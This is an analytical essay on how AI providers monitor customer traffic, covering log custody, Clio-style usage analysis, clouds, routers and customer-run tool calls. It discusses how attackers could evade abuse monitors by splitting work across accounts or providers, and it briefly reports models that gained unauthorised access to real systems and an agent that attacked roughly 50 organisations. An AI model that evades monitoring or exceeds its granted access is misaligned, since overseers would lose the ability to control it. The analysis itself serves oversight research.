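Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that keeping custody of its logs lets the bank use frontier models and still meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators. But the provider's monitoring software can read the conversations, because it has to decrypt them before it can look for attacks.

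OpenAI and Anthropic both offer customer-managed encryption keys. In OpenAI's product, which is separate from PSP, the company never sees the customer's main key but needs permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that customers can audit the use of a key and remove Anthropic's access. A bank with such a key can find out that software decrypted ten thousand conversations last night and can stop it from doing so again, but the bank can't learn from the key's log what the software did with the text.

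Technical guarantees could narrow this gap. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running there. Together they could let a bank confirm that only an agreed detector reads its logs, and that the detector outputs only a category and a severity.

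Tetali calls this an open area and lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are probably the most difficult. Attackers change their methods, so the detector has to change too, and the bank hasn't checked the new version. The provider could show the bank the code each time, but anyone who learned the detection rules could use them to avoid detection. The bank may end up trusting an independent inspector, or the provider after all.

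Gogia also thinks verification is the hard part. He considers the approach itself entirely feasible, since security companies have worked with indirect indicators for a generation. He adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. When a company advertises monitoring and "zero" retention together, someone is therefore still retaining information, and under these systems it is usually the customer.

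### How much the monitoring catches

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The case for examining requests together is strong, but that doesn't mean either system does it well.

In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic refers to substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. This evidence shows that people attempt misuse, but not how much of it the software would detect.

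On July 30 the company also reported three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The review could show how quickly anyone noticed what the models were doing, which matters because EFS is meant to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions.

Attacks that span several customers seem particularly hard to detect when each customer holds its own logs. Suppose the thief has credentials from three banks and sends Monday's request through the first, Tuesday's through the second and Thursday's through the third. If Anthropic held all three sets of logs, its software could compare them. If each bank holds its own, the software would have to read all three stores and combine the results, which neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec describes. Pogorelec cites an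 operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Attackers that organised could presumably manage more than one account. OpenAI may have an advantage because it receives at least a category and a severity from every PSP customer, so it can notice when three banks set off the same kind of alert in one week.

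With OpenAI's short signal, a bank that pays its own staff to attack its systems, as many do to find weaknesses, will generate alerts that look much like the thief's. OpenAI can't read the conversations to tell the two apart. It can wait for the bank to explain, which gives a real attacker more time, or suspend the account, which may interrupt legitimate work. The bank can judge better if it has kept its logs and has people to read them. Gogia's point that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer applies to both systems, and Wells Fargo can carry that burden more easily than a small lender.

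An independent test could settle much of this. Testers would plant the same attacks under 30-day retention by the provider, under PSP and under EFS. They would spread some attacks over several days, some across accounts at one company and some across several companies, and mix them all with ordinary security work. If the customer-held systems caught about as many attacks without more false alarms, providers would have little reason to hold the logs. If those systems missed mainly the attacks spread across several companies, a provider could try sharing alerts between customers before asking for everybody's prompts again.

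### A critical system raises no alarm

Suppose the same bank uses the model to screen every payment for fraud, and payments stop if the screening stops. Like the triage software, the screening involves nothing that either monitoring system is meant to flag, so better detection wouldn't produce an alert.

In principle, software that can return "possible cyberattack, high severity" could also return "appears to screen live payments", if the bank agreed. The provider would then learn something about how the bank uses the model without receiving any of the text. It still wouldn't learn whether the bank could switch to another model or do the checks by hand for a day, because the prompts don't need to mention that.

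The talks that produced EFS were a better opportunity to learn how customers depend on the model. One customer that Anthropic quotes says it runs critical infrastructure. Another, the financial technology firm FIS, says it powers the infrastructure behind how money moves. Anthropic learned this by talking to its customers, which didn't require storing any prompts. Its account of the talks covers monitoring, storage and human review, but not what would happen to a bank's payments if the model became unavailable.

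Anthropic may have asked customers which of their systems would stop working without Claude, and not published the answers. An auditor could find out by asking a few EFS customers the same question and checking whether Anthropic already had those systems on record.

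## What providers learn by analysing usage

Providers can analyse the same traffic they check for attacks to learn what people use their models for, including uses such as payment screening that attack-detection software ignores. Customers send far more text than any staff could read, and much of it is confidential, so providers use a model to read it and show their researchers only totals.

### How Clio works

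The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the system to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without revealing any individual's searches.

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks Claude to help her appeal against a parking fine, and mentions her name, street and employer. Clio may include her conversation in a random sample. A small, cheap model then reads the whole exchange and answers fixed questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. One facet is the task the user wants done. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, so its answer might be "to write an appeal against a parking fine". Ordinary code works out simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

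Another program then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Clio can produce thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because people who run networks of fake accounts could use it to estimate how much they can do without forming a cluster of their own.

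Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The parking appeal might end up under "Help write appeals against fines and fees", within a broader category such as legal help.

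Finally, a model scores the descriptions for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. This makes sense for privacy, but it also removes the names of hospitals and banks, which a map of critical uses would need first.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was 84% accurate on a similar set about harmful subjects. Anthropic's staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

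Those figures are for sorting conversations by topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells researchers not to cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original tests didn't cover. A judgment about how much depends on an answer would also need its own test.

Anthropic's automated auditor detected private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that private facts could still leak through these layers in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London attack the data it released in August 2026, and the team couldn't identify any users.

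The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool because the cluster's description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. Software tends to send the same phrases repeatedly, so a provider might use them to recognise an application and learn where its model is in use. Anthropic wants to prevent such links in its published data and plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

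### What the published studies cover

The first Clio results left out all of Anthropic's business customers. Among consumers, web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations.

The September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's regular series on AI and work, was the first to include a large fraction of the company's direct API traffic. Anthropic classed 77% of business uses as automated, meaning the customer handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was still moving from conversations on Claude.ai to automated work through the API. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, down from 24% in November 2025. PPC Land (2026) puts the report's sample at one million conversations.

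Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest edition, samples conversations from every day instead of using week-long samples like earlier editions. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The report also classifies what Claude produces. Among conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. An appendix gives the equivalent figures for the API.

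OpenAI published its first in-depth study of ChatGPT use on September 15, 2025, according to TechRadar's *How people use ChatGPT* (2025). An automated pipeline examined the messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. TechFinitive's *Meaningful AI work* notes that the study covered only consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* added business accounts and found that writing, research, programming and analysis made up most messages in a department's first three months.

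OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) followed in December. Automated systems classified the messages, and no OpenAI employee reviewed individual customers' data for the analysis. OpenAI had more than seven million workplace seats, and weekly ChatGPT Enterprise messages had grown about eightfold since November 2024. In early 2026 the company started Signals, a regularly updated series on AI use. OpenAI's examples for policymakers cover uneven adoption between regions, growth in work use, and whether AI supplements or replaces people's work.

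| Study | Sample and period | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2024 | 1 million conversations, October 17–24, 2024 | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 million conversations, February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai and the direct API |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A slice of each day's conversations, including April and May 2026; no total in the main text | Claude.ai, Cowork, Claude Code and the direct API |
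| OpenAI's ChatGPT study, as ITPro reports it | 1.5 million queries | Consumer ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, workplace report | OpenAI's usage data and outside studies | ChatGPT and ChatGPT Enterprise |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Aggregated usage data, and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies | Business products |

These studies therefore now include business traffic, but they still omit important parts of it. Anthropic's direct API figures cover only requests sent straight to Anthropic, so they leave out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud platform, such as the triage vendor in the earlier example.

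Customers with ZDR leave no stored text to sample. The 2024 Clio paper excludes them, and the June report's main text doesn't mention them.

### Tasks are easier to see than consequences

As with the triage prompts, a provider can identify a task correctly and still not know the use context. If Clio filed "Summarise this record" under document summaries, the label would be correct whether the summary went into an archive that nobody opens or to a benefits officer who used it to decide whether to stop someone's payments.

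Researchers at Stanford tried to measure consequences more directly, in a pilot that let three outside groups study Claude usage. Each group got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent among these tasks.

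This suggests that a model can infer more about the stakes than the record example implies. But the pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers. People who want legal advice from a chatbot usually explain their situation, because the advice would be useless otherwise, but a program can get a useful summary without supplying that context.

Nobody could check the classifications against the conversations either, or against what happened afterwards. Anthropic warns that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even if nothing supports it. In its hypothetical example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude infers that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers sitting still. Claude could easily make the same kind of mistake when asked how critical each request is.

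A task can also be consequential without depending on the model. A contract that Claude drafts may bind a company for years, but the company's lawyers can write it themselves if Claude is unavailable.

The other measures in these studies don't show how much harm an error could do. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale of 1 to 5. Games score high and translations low, but a mistranslated drug label could do far more harm than a bad game. The amount of text is no better as a guide. Conversations that match pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens, the units in which models process text, as those that match statistical assistants' tasks.

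OpenAI's December figures show an eightfold rise in messages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes the figures as a sign that AI is becoming "mission-critical infrastructure", which may well be true, but a rise in messages isn't enough to establish it.

### Twenty requests in a million

Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to turn each emergency call into an address and a priority. It makes 20,000 requests a month, about one every two minutes. The provider handles a billion requests a month for all its customers.

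The ambulance service accounts for 0.002% of the traffic, so a random sample of one million requests will contain about 20 of its requests. The number may be 12 or 28 by chance, but it will almost never be zero, so sampling will almost always pick up the system. However, all of these requests come from one account. If Clio puts them in a cluster of their own, it will remove that cluster, because a cluster must contain several accounts.

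Clio might instead group the ambulance calls with similar requests from other customers. They would then be counted in a cluster called something like "Extract addresses and other details from call transcripts", alongside taxi bookings and pizza orders, and an analyst who read that description would have no reason to think of ambulances. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, which could have much the same effect.

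A bigger sample wouldn't solve this. If the provider analysed all one billion requests, it would have 20,000 from the ambulance service, but they would still come from one account. If a software vendor served thirty such services through its own account, the rule could hide all thirty services and their 600,000 requests.

### Single accounts, sales records and surveys

Providers can waive the account rule, and Anthropic does so to find misuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Clio's safety runs drop the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic also runs these searches on some direct API traffic, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). On Claude.ai, it has found networks of accounts that produced search-engine spam and others that resold access to Claude without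 permission.

A provider could use the same method to look for dependence. It could take 100 requests from each of 100,000 business accounts, so that an ambulance service was examined as closely as a marketing agency a thousand times its size. A model could then describe what each account's software seems to do. At the 2024 paper's estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, analysing these ten million requests would cost about $5,000.

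So cost is not much of an obstacle, but consent might be. Customers who didn't want Anthropic to store their prompts may not want it to keep a record of how they use Claude either. Tamkin and colleagues describe account-level work on abuse and the accuracy of safety filters. They don't describe using it to find customers who couldn't do without Claude.

Sales records may be more informative, since an ambulance service that negotiates a contract will probably say what it does. OpenAI can evidently sort its customers by industry, since its workplace report describes slower adoption in healthcare, with growth in clinical documentation and administrative work. This shows that ChatGPT is used in healthcare, but not whether any ward depends on it. The published studies don't reveal whether either company combines its contracts, sales notes and support requests into a list of critical uses. Even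 a complete list would cover only the organisations that buy directly, unless vendors named their own customers.

Both companies also run surveys. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers about how they and their companies had adopted AI. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users about their tasks, pay, job security and hopes for the future. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, using what it calls privacy-preserving methods.

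An ambulance dispatcher would probably never receive either survey, because dispatchers use the ambulance service's software and may not have a ChatGPT or Claude account. The person to ask is whoever runs that software, and the useful questions would fit on one page: what would stop working if the model went down, how soon someone could get hurt, and how long staff could do the work by hand.

Anthropic's way of linking answers to usage could also help show how much providers can learn from traffic. A provider could recruit several hundred API customers, including vendors, and put those questions to the organisations that run the finished systems. Separately, a model would try to answer the same questions from the traffic alone. If the model's errors were mainly about systems with very short prompts, providers could ask developers to add a line stating what the software is for. If it did badly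 even with detailed prompts, providers would have to keep asking customers.

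## Clouds, resellers and model routers

A provider can ask customers how they use its model only if it knows who they are. Many organisations get the model through another company, which may withhold the prompts, the customer's name or both from the provider.

### Four ways to buy the same model

The triage vendor from the earlier example could buy access to Claude from a cloud platform that hosts the model itself, such as Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a copy of Claude on its own machines and answers the vendor's requests there. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps each provider's models in a separate account, which the provider can't access.

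The vendor could instead use a marketplace offer, where it signs up and pays through the cloud but the provider runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one in which AWS checks who is calling and handles the billing, while Anthropic processes every prompt under its own data terms. On Bedrock, the vendor also pays through AWS, but Anthropic handles none of the prompts.

The hospital group gets the model inside the vendor's software, so it buys neither of these. IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, makes its customers agree to Google's and Anthropic's terms as well as its own, so a customer may have to follow Anthropic's rules without ever having had an Anthropic account.

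The fourth option is a router, also called an aggregator or gateway, which forwards requests to many companies' models under one account. The vendor pays one bill and can switch from Claude to GPT by changing the model name in its code.

These routes can combine. A router may buy Claude from Bedrock, and a software vendor may buy from the router, which puts three companies between Anthropic and the hospital.

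### What the clouds pass on

The table compares the standard terms for customers without zero data retention (ZDR). For Bedrock and Google Cloud, it covers the Fable models, which have the strictest rules.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who holds stored prompts | Who monitors abuse | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | No prompts or answers |
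| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own | Anthropic | Prompts, answers, classifier scores, identifiers and usage data |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google | Google, for up to 30 days | Google, with tools from the provider | Unclear, because Google's and Anthropic's descriptions conflict |
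| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Much the same as in a direct sale |

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, treats its two best-known suppliers in opposite ways. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and states that customers' prompts and completions "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts for review. AI models do most of the reviewing, and authorised Microsoft employees do the rest. If a criminal uses GPT through Foundry to write phishing emails, Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, has a chance of noticing.

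Claude customers can choose whose machines to use, but Anthropic operates the service either way. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, if a customer chooses Microsoft's machines, its prompts stay there, including any that Anthropic's safety systems flag for review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data still go to Anthropic's systems. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

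Foundry's classic catalog offers some other companies' models on a third set of terms. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that Microsoft doesn't share prompts with the model's publisher, but may share customers' contact details and how much they use the model. This information wouldn't help the publisher catch a cyberattack, but it might be more useful than prompts for finding out who depends on the model, because the publisher can contact heavy users and ask.

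Some customers avoid any route that gives the provider their text. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says that a big Dutch bank bars Claude through Foundry because of how Foundry handles data for Anthropic's models. That is an anonymous remark about one bank, but Anthropic itself advises organisations in regulated industries to use Bedrock if they need certain US government security approvals, readiness for health privacy law, or AWS as the only company that processes their data. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic sees no prompts on Bedrock, so it can't see some of the most critical work done with its models.

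Bedrock's terms have already changed once, to give Anthropic access to customer data for some models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review. For every earlier model, the data had stayed inside AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

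AWS has since replaced that arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS keeps the text and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. The old setting still exists, but AWS no longer shares anything under it. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask about their use, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may suspend customers who don't reply. AWS doesn't mention passing its findings on to Anthropic.

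Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In the Google-managed version, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Fable and Mythos, as it does for the other models it designates "Advanced AI", including OpenAI's newest GPT families. Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's abuse monitoring page, however, says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That sentence names only the models from June, so it may be left over from an arrangement like the one AWS dropped. Both statements could also be true if Anthropic's software reads the logs inside Google's cloud. Customers can't tell from the published terms which explanation is correct.

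Even a company that offers its own models on its own cloud may hold little of its customers' text. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging, and these are probably the larger customers.

### Inside a router request

Suppose a small company's software uses Claude to summarise doctors' letters and reaches it through a router. Routers call whichever company runs the model the "provider", but "host" is clearer here because that company may be Amazon rather than Anthropic.

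The company's request includes a key for its account with the router. The router then needs a second key, for the host. It can use its own, which makes the router the host's customer, or one from the company's account with the host, which gives Anthropic the company's name. But the router may not always use the company's key. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, a guide from a small gateway, notes that if a customer's own key fails, the gateway uses its own instead. The company's requests then arrive under the gateway's name, even though its software hasn't changed.

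**The application's name.** On OpenRouter, a large router, a developer can add a header to its requests with its app's web address. OpenRouter uses this to rank apps publicly and to show which ones use each model most, so Anthropic could learn a popular app's name from the rankings. But the header is optional, and the makers of an internal hospital tool, for example, have no obvious reason to want the publicity.

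A developer using OpenRouter can list hosts in order of preference. If those hosts are unavailable, OpenRouter moves to the next best one, unless the developer has turned off the "allow_fallbacks" field, which is on by default. By default, a host ignores any settings in the request that it doesn't support, so the replacement may behave a little differently.

Vercel, which runs a competing service, gives an example of this for a Claude request in *Zero Data Retention on AI Gateway*. The log in the example lists Anthropic first and Bedrock second, both on the gateway's own keys. If Anthropic's service fails, the summaries continue through Bedrock. Anthropic sees the gateway's requests fall but can't tell whether the work has stopped or moved. Providers normally learn who depends on them during an outage, because those customers call. Customers behind a good router have no need to call, and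 in one sense they depend less on Anthropic's own service. They still depend on Claude, though, and a fault in the model would also affect them on Bedrock.

By default, OpenRouter may send requests to hosts that store data. A developer can exclude those hosts or restrict a request to hosts that offer zero data retention (ZDR). Vercel lets a customer apply the ZDR restriction to single requests or to a whole team, and in its example this reduces the possible attempts from five to two. Vercel negotiated the ZDR agreements itself, so a provider that grants ZDR to a gateway may be granting it to customers it doesn't know about.

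Tangle won't send zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests through the independent operators on its network. These operators report which host they use, and Tangle can't verify their reports. Tangle also doesn't send ZDR requests through LiteLLM, a routing program with its own chain of fallbacks. A router's staff may therefore not know where a request ends up either.

### OpenRouter's view across providers

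A router's staff can compare how the same customers use competing models, which no single provider can do. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. According to a summary of the study, also titled *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), OpenRouter serves more than 5 million developers and covers over 300 models.

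Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open models' share of the weekly total rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks. DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens. Anthropic could have seen that a customer was sending it less work over that period, but not that the work had gone to DeepSeek. DeepSeek couldn't have counted all use of its models, because other companies can run them.

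The study also followed groups of users over time and found that some early users of a model stay with it far longer than people who arrive later. It attributes this to the model fitting their needs unusually well, but their staying might equally be a sign of dependence, which a router has the data to investigate. If an app's requests move to another model in an afternoon with no drop in volume, the app can evidently manage without the first model. If a developer names one model and turns fallbacks off, the app probably depends on that model, or at least the developer thinks it does. The first model's provider would see only whether the customer left or stayed.

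OpenRouter's data are much weaker on what customers use models for. Aubakirova and colleagues had only metadata, such as times, token counts and whether a request used tools. For topics, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced from a random 0.25% of prompts and responses, under a scheme that gives customers a discount for opting in. Customers with confidential records, such as hospitals, have a good reason not to opt in. The labels were categories such as programming, roleplay and translation, and the classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which might contain only the developer's standing instructions. Consistent labels go back only to May 2025.

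The location data is also rough, because it comes from billing addresses. If a clinic in Nairobi uses software from a vendor in California, its requests count as American.

The study calls OpenRouter a representative lens on how people use language models, but I would not assume this holds for critical systems. People choose a router partly because they want to switch models easily. A company that has built everything around one model and negotiated a contract for it has less reason to use a router, so the sample probably understates dependence on a single model.

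### Resale without permission

Some resellers have no agreement with the provider. They open accounts, often many, and sell access to people who want a lower price or who live where the provider doesn't offer its service. Several strangers may share one login, or the reseller may spread one customer's requests over a pool of accounts so that no single account shows suspiciously heavy use.

In these cases the provider receives all the prompts but attributes them to the wrong person. Metadata may reveal the reseller, for instance if one account is active at every hour of the day, in a dozen languages, on unrelated tasks. An authorised router's account looks much the same, so the provider has to know which of its customers are routers before it can identify unauthorised resellers.

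Tamkin and colleagues reported resale networks on Claude.ai, so a provider can detect some resale. The total is unknown because resellers that avoid detection aren't counted. The reported networks are also cases of misuse. If a contractor secretly built a clinic's software on resold access, everyone who knew would have a reason to hide it, and the clinic could lose the service when the provider closed the accounts.

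### How much the provider loses

The argument that intermediaries keep providers from seeing downstream use is strong for prompts but much weaker for customers' identities. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a form that Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to fill in. It asks for the company's name, website and industry, whether the users are inside or outside the company, and what the company will use the model for. The last answer can be up to 8,192 characters long, which is enough to describe a specific use, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency.

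The form is less useful than it sounds. AWS normally grants access as soon as the customer submits it, without anyone having to read it first. One form can cover all of a company's accounts, and a hospital that signs up for a staff chatbot doesn't have to fill in another when it adds triage. One of Bedrock's two endpoints doesn't require the form at all, and it offers the Fable models too. AWS doesn't explain who reads the answers. Google shared details from its Google Cloud access form with Anthropic, which then approved or refused the request, according to *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a forum answer from the time of that older model.

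Customers who want the most privacy may have to identify themselves to the model provider. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that OpenAI approves zero data retention (ZDR) for its main models on Google's platform one project at a time, even if the customer already has ZDR directly from OpenAI. AWS decides on ZDR in coordination with the model's provider. OpenAI or Anthropic could use this approval process to ask what would happen if the customer's system failed.

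Contracts can also pass obligations down the chain. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires resellers to impose equivalent duties on their own customers and to give Google rights it can enforce directly against those customers. In July 2026 Google Cloud clarified its partner terms on dealing with potential abuse by these customers. These clauses let Google act against companies it has no contract with, but they don't give Google, let alone Anthropic, any information about who those companies are or what they do.

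The best evidence against the claim is Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models, which applies wherever a customer buys them. On Bedrock, if a customer's settings don't permit human review, any request to Fable fails with an error unless AWS has approved that customer for zero data retention. Anthropic can therefore set conditions on use it can't see, on machines it can't access, and have AWS enforce them.

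This may be good enough for dealing with misuse, because somebody is monitoring each platform and AWS can stop an attack on Bedrock without Anthropic's help. It is again weak against an attacker who splits up the work, this time between accounts at AWS, Google and Anthropic.

Intermediaries interfere much more with tracking dependence, because that information has to come from customers and gets worse with every company in between. The vendor fills in the form on Bedrock and needn't mention the hospitals. A router may not supply the name of the vendor or the hospitals. AWS is in some ways better placed than Anthropic to do the counting, since it has accounts for the customers of every model it runs, but it doesn't see customers who buy elsewhere.

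A recall drill would show how much the companies between Anthropic and the end user matter. Anthropic would pretend to have found a fault that affects medical requests and try to warn every organisation at risk within a day. A hundred participating hospitals, whose software reaches Claude by different routes, would record when a warning arrived and who sent it. If hospitals whose vendors use Bedrock or a router heard as quickly as those whose vendors buy directly from Anthropic, the number of companies in between wouldn't matter much. If many of them heard nothing, the organisers could trace the warning down each chain to the company that had failed to pass it on.

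## Tools that run on the customer's side

Even if a warning reached every hospital, the provider still wouldn't know what the software had done with the model's answers. Many of those answers are tool calls, which the customer's software usually carries out on machines the provider can't see.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a water company builds an assistant for a pumping station's control room. An operator types that there is a leak on Mill Road. The company's software sends Claude this message along with a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a plain-English description and a schema, which is a template for the details the model has to fill in. One tool closes a valve, and its schema has a space for the valve's number.

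If Claude decides that this tool fits, it stops writing and returns something like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_4821",
  "name": "close_valve",
  "input": { "valve": 7 }
}
```

The "id" lets the software match a later result to this call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. Nothing has happened to the valve yet, because the model can't carry out the call itself. The company's software reads the call and then carries it out, refuses it or checks with a person first. It then normally sends Claude a new request containing the conversation so far and a result such as "valve 7 closed". Claude may call another tool, such as one that reads the water pressure, and the cycle repeats until Claude writes a final answer.

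According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives a tool's schema and the result the software returns, but never the code behind the tool. If a programmer connected a tool named "close_valve" to the wrong valve, the exchange would look normal to Anthropic.

### Who runs the tool

Providers run some tools themselves. When Claude searches the web or runs code in Anthropic's hosted environment, Anthropic's machines run the tool and return the output to the model, sometimes several times within one request. The provider can therefore see both the commands and their output, although OpenAI, for example, deletes the working files when the temporary machine expires.

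Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run. Some customers use ready-made schemas from Anthropic for common jobs, such as running shell commands or controlling a desktop. The customer's machine still carries out the commands, but Anthropic sees the exact command the model wrote and, for desktop control, usually receives screenshots too.

A third company may also run the tool. Applications usually connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a standard format, so a maker of valve controllers could publish one, and any application that supports MCP could use it.

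How much the provider sees then depends on who contacts the server. A customer can give OpenAI the server's address and let OpenAI make the call, and OpenAI's record then includes the details the model sent and the server's reply. This works even for a server on the customer's private network, through a tunnel that OpenAI supplies. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, Anthropic's version reaches only servers on the public internet and isn't covered by zero data retention. The customers who most want privacy therefore have a reason to avoid it. If the customer's own software contacts the server, the provider sees the same as for any other customer-run tool.

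The table assumes that the customer buys directly from the provider and that the provider can read the text.

| Who runs the tool | Request | Execution | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The full call | Commands, output and errors | What happens on its own machines, but not what the customer does with the output |
| The customer | The tool's schema and the call | Nothing | What the customer's software reports, if anything |
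| An MCP server that the provider contacts | The server's address, its tool list and the call | The server's reply or error message | What the server reports |
| An MCP server that the customer contacts | The tool's schema and the call | Nothing | What the customer's software passes on |

MCP servers receive much less of the conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture description, the application keeps the full history and gives each server only the context it needs. The controller's maker may therefore learn that valve 7 closed but not that anyone had mentioned a leak. The provider knows about the leak, but its only evidence that the valve closed is a line of text.

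### What "close valve 7" might mean

From the API, the call above could be any of these:

- A test. The company's engineers are trying out a new version of the assistant, and "close_valve" is a few lines of code that always return the same text.
- A simulation. The assistant is connected to a program for training operators, in which closing valve 7 lowers the pressure in an imaginary Mill Road.
- A proposal. The software has put the call on an operator's screen, and the operator hasn't answered yet.
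- A real command. A motor is closing the valve.

The result returned to the model may not show whether a tool call acted on a real system. A test, a simulator and the real system can all return "valve 7 closed", and the software may return nothing if it needs nothing more from the model. A good simulator is supposed to look real, though there may be clues elsewhere, such as a system prompt that mentions a training exercise or ten thousand identical leaks in one night.

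The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware, prompts, internal computations and outputs as places where companies can monitor AI. A provider that hosts its own model can monitor all four and still not see what a customer's tool does with the model's output, such as whether it opens a valve.

Providers also can't easily tell whether a person approved a tool call. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it sends data to an MCP server. It sees the approval arrive, but the developer's program sends it and could approve everything automatically. MCP itself doesn't require approval. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% stop for approval before running a tool. Of these applications, NextChat passes the model's request straight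 to the tool and only logs it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog box that the user has to answer. A provider would receive much the same call from both. The study covered public software projects, so the percentage may be quite different in control rooms.

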